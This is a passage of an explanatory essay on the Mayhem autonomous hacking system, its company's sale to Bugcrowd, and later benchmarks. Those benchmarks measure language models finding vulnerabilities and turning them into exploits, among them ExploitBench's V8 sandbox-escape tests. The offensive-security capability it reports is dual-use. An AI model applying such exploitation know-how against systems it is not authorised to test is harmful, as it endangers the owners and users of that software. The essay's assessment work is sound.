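In the same case study, the company wrote that the department had chosen Mayhem to find vulnerabilities, write patches and install them in real time. That sounds like the version of Mayhem that competed in the contest, but it does not fit Brumley's 2020 explanation of why automatic patching would have to wait, or the Defense Innovation Unit's description of a tool that finds flaws and generates tests.

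HigherGov's contract record *HQ086025CE022* (2025) shows that the Missile Defense Agency awarded ForAllSecure a smaller research contract, worth $1,974,601, shortly before the company's sale. The contract was for work on describing software vulnerabilities automatically, which began on September 29, 2025, and was to last two years. The government had committed the full amount, which it had not done with the $45 million.

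### Funding and sale

ForAllSecure raised $36 million. The venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates provided $15 million in the first major round. The same firm and Koch Disruptive Technologies led a second round of $21 million in 2022, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. Bugcrowd dates the first commercial product to 2019, although Brumley told CyberScoop in 2017 that some private technology firms were already using the technology. The Stack named Cloudflare and the consulting firm Deloitte among ForAllSecure's customers.

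By the time of the sale, the company had renamed itself Mayhem Security after its product. Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to test its customers' systems, announced the purchase on November 4, 2025, without giving a price. Mayhem Security had 11 employees, and CRN reported that all were joining Bugcrowd. The announcement quoted Brumley as Mayhem Security's chief executive and gave no new title for him.

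Bugcrowd told Kovacs, in *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*, that the deal had nearly doubled its valuation, last reported at over $1 billion in 2024. Taken literally, this would make Mayhem, a company of 11 people, worth almost as much as the rest of Bugcrowd. Without a price or a published valuation, the claim is weak evidence of what Mayhem was worth.

Bugcrowd planned to combine Mayhem's automated testing during development with human testing of finished software. In July 2026, it launched Savant Pathseeker, a tool whose AI agents continuously attack a customer's web applications and APIs and prove that the flaws they find are exploitable. The tool overlaps with Mayhem's API product, but SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) describes a system that runs on frontier AI models, with added skills from Bugcrowd's security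 testers, and does not mention Mayhem. It is unclear whether Pathseeker uses any of Mayhem's technology.

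## What the win is taken to show about AI and hacking

The day after it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mayhem became the first machine to enter the main capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON. It played against human teams and finished last of 15.

Mike Walker, the DARPA program manager who had launched the machine contest, said in DARPA's announcement of the results that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," and added that automation could have an advantage in the first few minutes.

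LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the DEF CON contest, gave Mayhem 72,047 points. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem had 73,368. Brumley called the machine competitive and wrote that it was beating some teams on two of the three days. Rebert said it was second or third to last for most of the game. Many of Mayhem's points may have come from simply keeping services running, so its score may overstate its ability. In the machine contest, which used the same platform, a competitor that did nothing would have earned 96% of Mayhem's total.

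Technical problems also affected the result. In an episode of ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, team members explained that DARPA's organizers feared leaks from their own game system, so the DEF CON organizers had to build a separate one with the same interface and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. Its records of network traffic swapped the sender and receiver, so an attack on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem. Human players noticed and read the records backward, but Mayhem could not use them. The DEF CON rules let people help the machine, so Rebert spent a night fixing the problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes. Ned, who had worked on both Mayhem and the Carnegie Mellon team, said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

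The programs were also harder. Nighswander recalled a dozen or fewer, all very difficult, while most of the programs in the machine contest had been easy or moderately difficult.

Mayhem did surprise its opponents at least once. One service had a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the space meant for it. The Carnegie Mellon players could crash the service with it but thought a full exploit would be too much trouble. George Hotz, known for unlocking the first iPhone, was still working on one when Mayhem used the bug against them. Its exploit changed the last byte of a saved address, which made the program restore the wrong variables. It then attacked the program again in that state.

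Teams also copied Mayhem's patches. A human team might hide a backdoor in a patch for rivals to copy, but Nighswander knew from building the system that Mayhem would not do this.

### Brumley's views from 2016 to 2026

Brumley concluded from the match that people and machines have different strengths. In his 2018 article, he credited people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scale. People use intuition to spot suspicious parts of a program and creativity to invent new kinds of attack, such as working out a secret from how long a program takes to answer. A machine looks only for the kinds of flaw it has been programmed to find, but it can look for them in every program in the world. Brumley was running a company that sold such a machine, though the strengths his table listed for people were the more flattering ones.

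In an undated article for Infosecurity Magazine, written after the win, he said he was "not sold" on products that promised to defend a network through machine learning without human help. Attackers can change their methods to evade a trained detector. Real intrusions are also rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example where 10 of a million events are intrusions and a detector is right 99% of the time, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches about 10 intrusions. He had more confidence in autonomous software testing, because a crash found by a fuzzer is real and an attacker does not choose which programs the defender runs.

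In 2020, Brumley told Simonite that Mayhem should assist experts, not replace them. He also said that year that automatic patching would take years to turn into a product. He sounded bolder in 2022. The announcement of his keynote, *Is the Future of AppSec Human?*, says that DARPA had asked whether an autonomous system could secure software and that "the answer was yes". It asks how to get the world to adopt this "proven fully automatic approach".

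After Bugcrowd bought the company, he again stressed human control, telling Pandagle in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer* that a person should watch over AI agents because they hallucinate and can confidently do harm. He said Mayhem had won because it checked its own work while rivals fielded broken patches. That is partly right, since at least two rivals badly slowed their own services, but it leaves out the long final stretch in which Mayhem kept its lead while contributing almost nothing.

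By May 2026, Brumley was Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer. Writing for Bugcrowd, he judged Mythos Preview, then a private model from the AI company Anthropic, comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist, better than most security researchers but below the very best. It had built one exploit using a method that human experts had dismissed as too complicated.

This looks like a real change of mind about creativity, although finding a new way to exploit a known flaw is a smaller feat than inventing a new class of attack. His commercial interest had also changed. Bugcrowd sells AI companies practice environments for training models to hack and patch. In a talk that year, *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) said it supplied some partners with up to 10,000 environments a month. He therefore has a business reason to say that models are improving quickly and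 that they need more training.

### Hacking without people

The most direct claim about the 2016 final is that machines hacked without human help. Members of the third-placed team wrote in the hacker magazine Phrack in 2017 that "for the first time, completely autonomous systems were hacking one another", but they also called the contest "only a first step". In his 2026 talk, Brumley cited the win and described the contest as the first DARPA challenge to show that fully autonomous hacking was possible.

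The literal claim is true, since officials would not even restart Mayhem when it failed. But the programs were small and purpose-built. They were also certain to contain flaws, so Mayhem never had to decide whether one was worth searching. Brumley made the same point about training language models, saying that telling a model to find a bug reveals that there is one.

Brumley said in the talk that half the contest's programs contained flaws unknown to their authors. The machines proved some of these, so they did more than find deliberately planted flaws.

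Whether Mayhem counts as AI depends on how the term is defined. Brumley's 2018 description of Mayhem covers fuzzing, symbolic execution, binary rewriting and a procedure for choosing patches, and mentions no component that learned from data. Its engineers also chose the signals it used to decide when to patch. Ned said on the podcast that people even have to tell such tools what counts as a bug, beyond an obvious crash. The final involved no language model, so it is evidence about automated program analysis but provides little evidence about how well a system trained on text and code can hack.

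### Defenders or attackers

In DARPA (2016), Walker called the result "clear proof of principle" that defense at machine speed was possible. The claim in the announcement before the DEF CON match was only that automation might "someday" overcome the attacker's structural advantages and give the defense "a chance at a fair fight".

ForAllSecure later drew a more alarming lesson. The episode about the final on its podcast, *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, opened with the claim that the contest had shown the world "what's coming -- autonomous adversaries", and with the question of how anyone could stop something that "increases its own cyber capabilities autonomously". No evidence from the contest suggests that Mayhem did that. It collected more inputs and patches as it played, but its engineers had set its methods beforehand. The company was also selling a defensive product, and fear of attackers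 helps sell such products.

The scores can't show whether automation favors attackers or defenders, because the rules set the relative value of attack and defense. Defenders received each program as soon as attackers did and could install a patch within minutes, which few organizations can do with the software they run. But they lost points for patching, and rivals could see the fix. Brumley's keynote announcement describes a different imbalance, in which defenders have to check software as fast as developers produce it, while an attacker needs only one exploitable bug.

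The machines in the 2016 final also had full authority to replace their owners' software, whereas a company has to decide whether to give a machine that authority. At a discussion published by the National Academies, a data scientist from US Cyber Command said that attackers were more likely than defenders to use AI, largely because defenders did not trust it.

More recent arguments rely on newer systems. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that AI could give average criminals an outsized advantage, but it expects defenders to benefit too and says nobody knows how attack and defense will develop. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 report from the policy institute IAPS, is more pessimistic, warning mainly that defenders cannot keep up because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automating their work.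 This argument is as much about organizations as about technology, and the 2016 contest tested only the technology.

### Did the contest speed up research?

Ned said in the episode about the final that DARPA had "certainly achieved" its goal of attracting excitement and investment. Rebert said the contest paid for two years of research on an important product. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* that Trail of Bits, another team, used its contest machine in commercial code audits even though it had missed the final. DARPA released the code the finalists produced, and in 2022 researchers were still using the contest's programs to test repair methods.

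This is good evidence that the contest paid for useful work, though it can't show how quickly the field would have moved without the contest. Carnegie Mellon had published its main papers on finding and exploiting flaws before the 2015 qualifying event, so the contest's contribution is clearest in patching and in combining the parts into one system.

Brumley also sees a link to language models. He said Bugcrowd's system for finding the flaws in its training environments came out of a decade of DARPA work, but he did not claim full credit for the models' progress.

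### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the final of a later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. The machines worked on the source code of large, real open-source projects, into which the organizers had inserted flaws. All seven finalists used language models to write patches. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws (77%) and correctly patched 43 (61%). According to Brumley, who says he designed the scoring, the finalists also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not inserted.

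These results did not depend on the tiny programs or artificial operating system used in the 2016 contest. But Brumley pointed out that the newer challenge checked only whether a machine could crash a program. The 2016 final required a working exploit, and Mayhem crashed 82% of the services but exploited only 11 of them. Judged by crashes alone, Mayhem did about as well as the 2025 systems, though on far easier programs.

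### Language models against hardened software

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested the step from a crash to an exploit, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, a model received a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, the source code and debugging tools. The model had 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool.

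The test has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line to running any code the attacker chooses. In between, the model has to gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a region meant to contain the damage from such flaws, and then escape it. The grader verifies each step independently. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random secret there and checks that the exploit returns it.

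Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight public models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. In a later talk, Brumley gave much higher figures, 73% for Mythos and 68% for GPT-5.5, without explaining why they differed from the earlier ones. Both models could trigger 39 of the 41 flaws, he said, so a test that counted only crashes would have rated them equal.

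Lee, who has reported over 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos transcripts and told The Decoder that Mythos worked like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. According to the article, an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $25, roughly a twelfth of the cost with Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute also found Mythos somewhat better than GPT-5.5 but much more expensive, the article reported.

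The research version of Mayhem did not try to defeat either of two common defenses, and most of the flaws that machines proved in the 2016 final were simple stack overflows. V8, by contrast, had all its usual defenses switched on. But the models had the source code and knew where the flaw was, while Mayhem started with only a binary.

Models can also find flaws themselves. In November 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) described how Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites used with WordPress, a system for building websites.

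Together, these systems have overcome most of the limits on what Mayhem could attack in 2016. They can handle real software and current defenses, they don't need planted flaws, and they can find routes of attack that nobody programmed into them. But unlike the 2016 final, none of these tests included opponents that were patching and attacking at the same time.

### What remains uncertain about patching

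Xu and colleagues also compared ways of using language models to write patches. They took 19 flaws in Java projects from the AI Cyber Challenge and gave each system the source code, an input that caused a crash, and the change that had introduced the flaw. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, repaired 16 of the flaws, while the best system built specifically for patching repaired 13.

A patch counted as correct if it stopped that particular crash and the program still passed its functional tests, even though a different input might still reach the same flaw. The 2016 contest tested patches more strictly, although its programs were much simpler. Patches had to withstand rivals who could study them and, in the qualifying event, exploits written by the programs' authors.

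Flaws that never cause a crash are even harder to patch. Brumley gave Pandagle the example of a shop that lets a customer send a gift as a web link. If someone posts the link on social media, anyone can claim the gift. The code works as written, so a machine would need information about what the shop intended before it could fix the flaw.

Even a correct patch protects nobody until people install it. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, and ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn that information into an exploit. Attackers sometimes need less information than a patch gives them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, which is much harder if a rumor is enough to find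 it. In October 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported on a major flaw that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. Details leaked online, and attempted attacks surged while researchers were still rushing to patch it.
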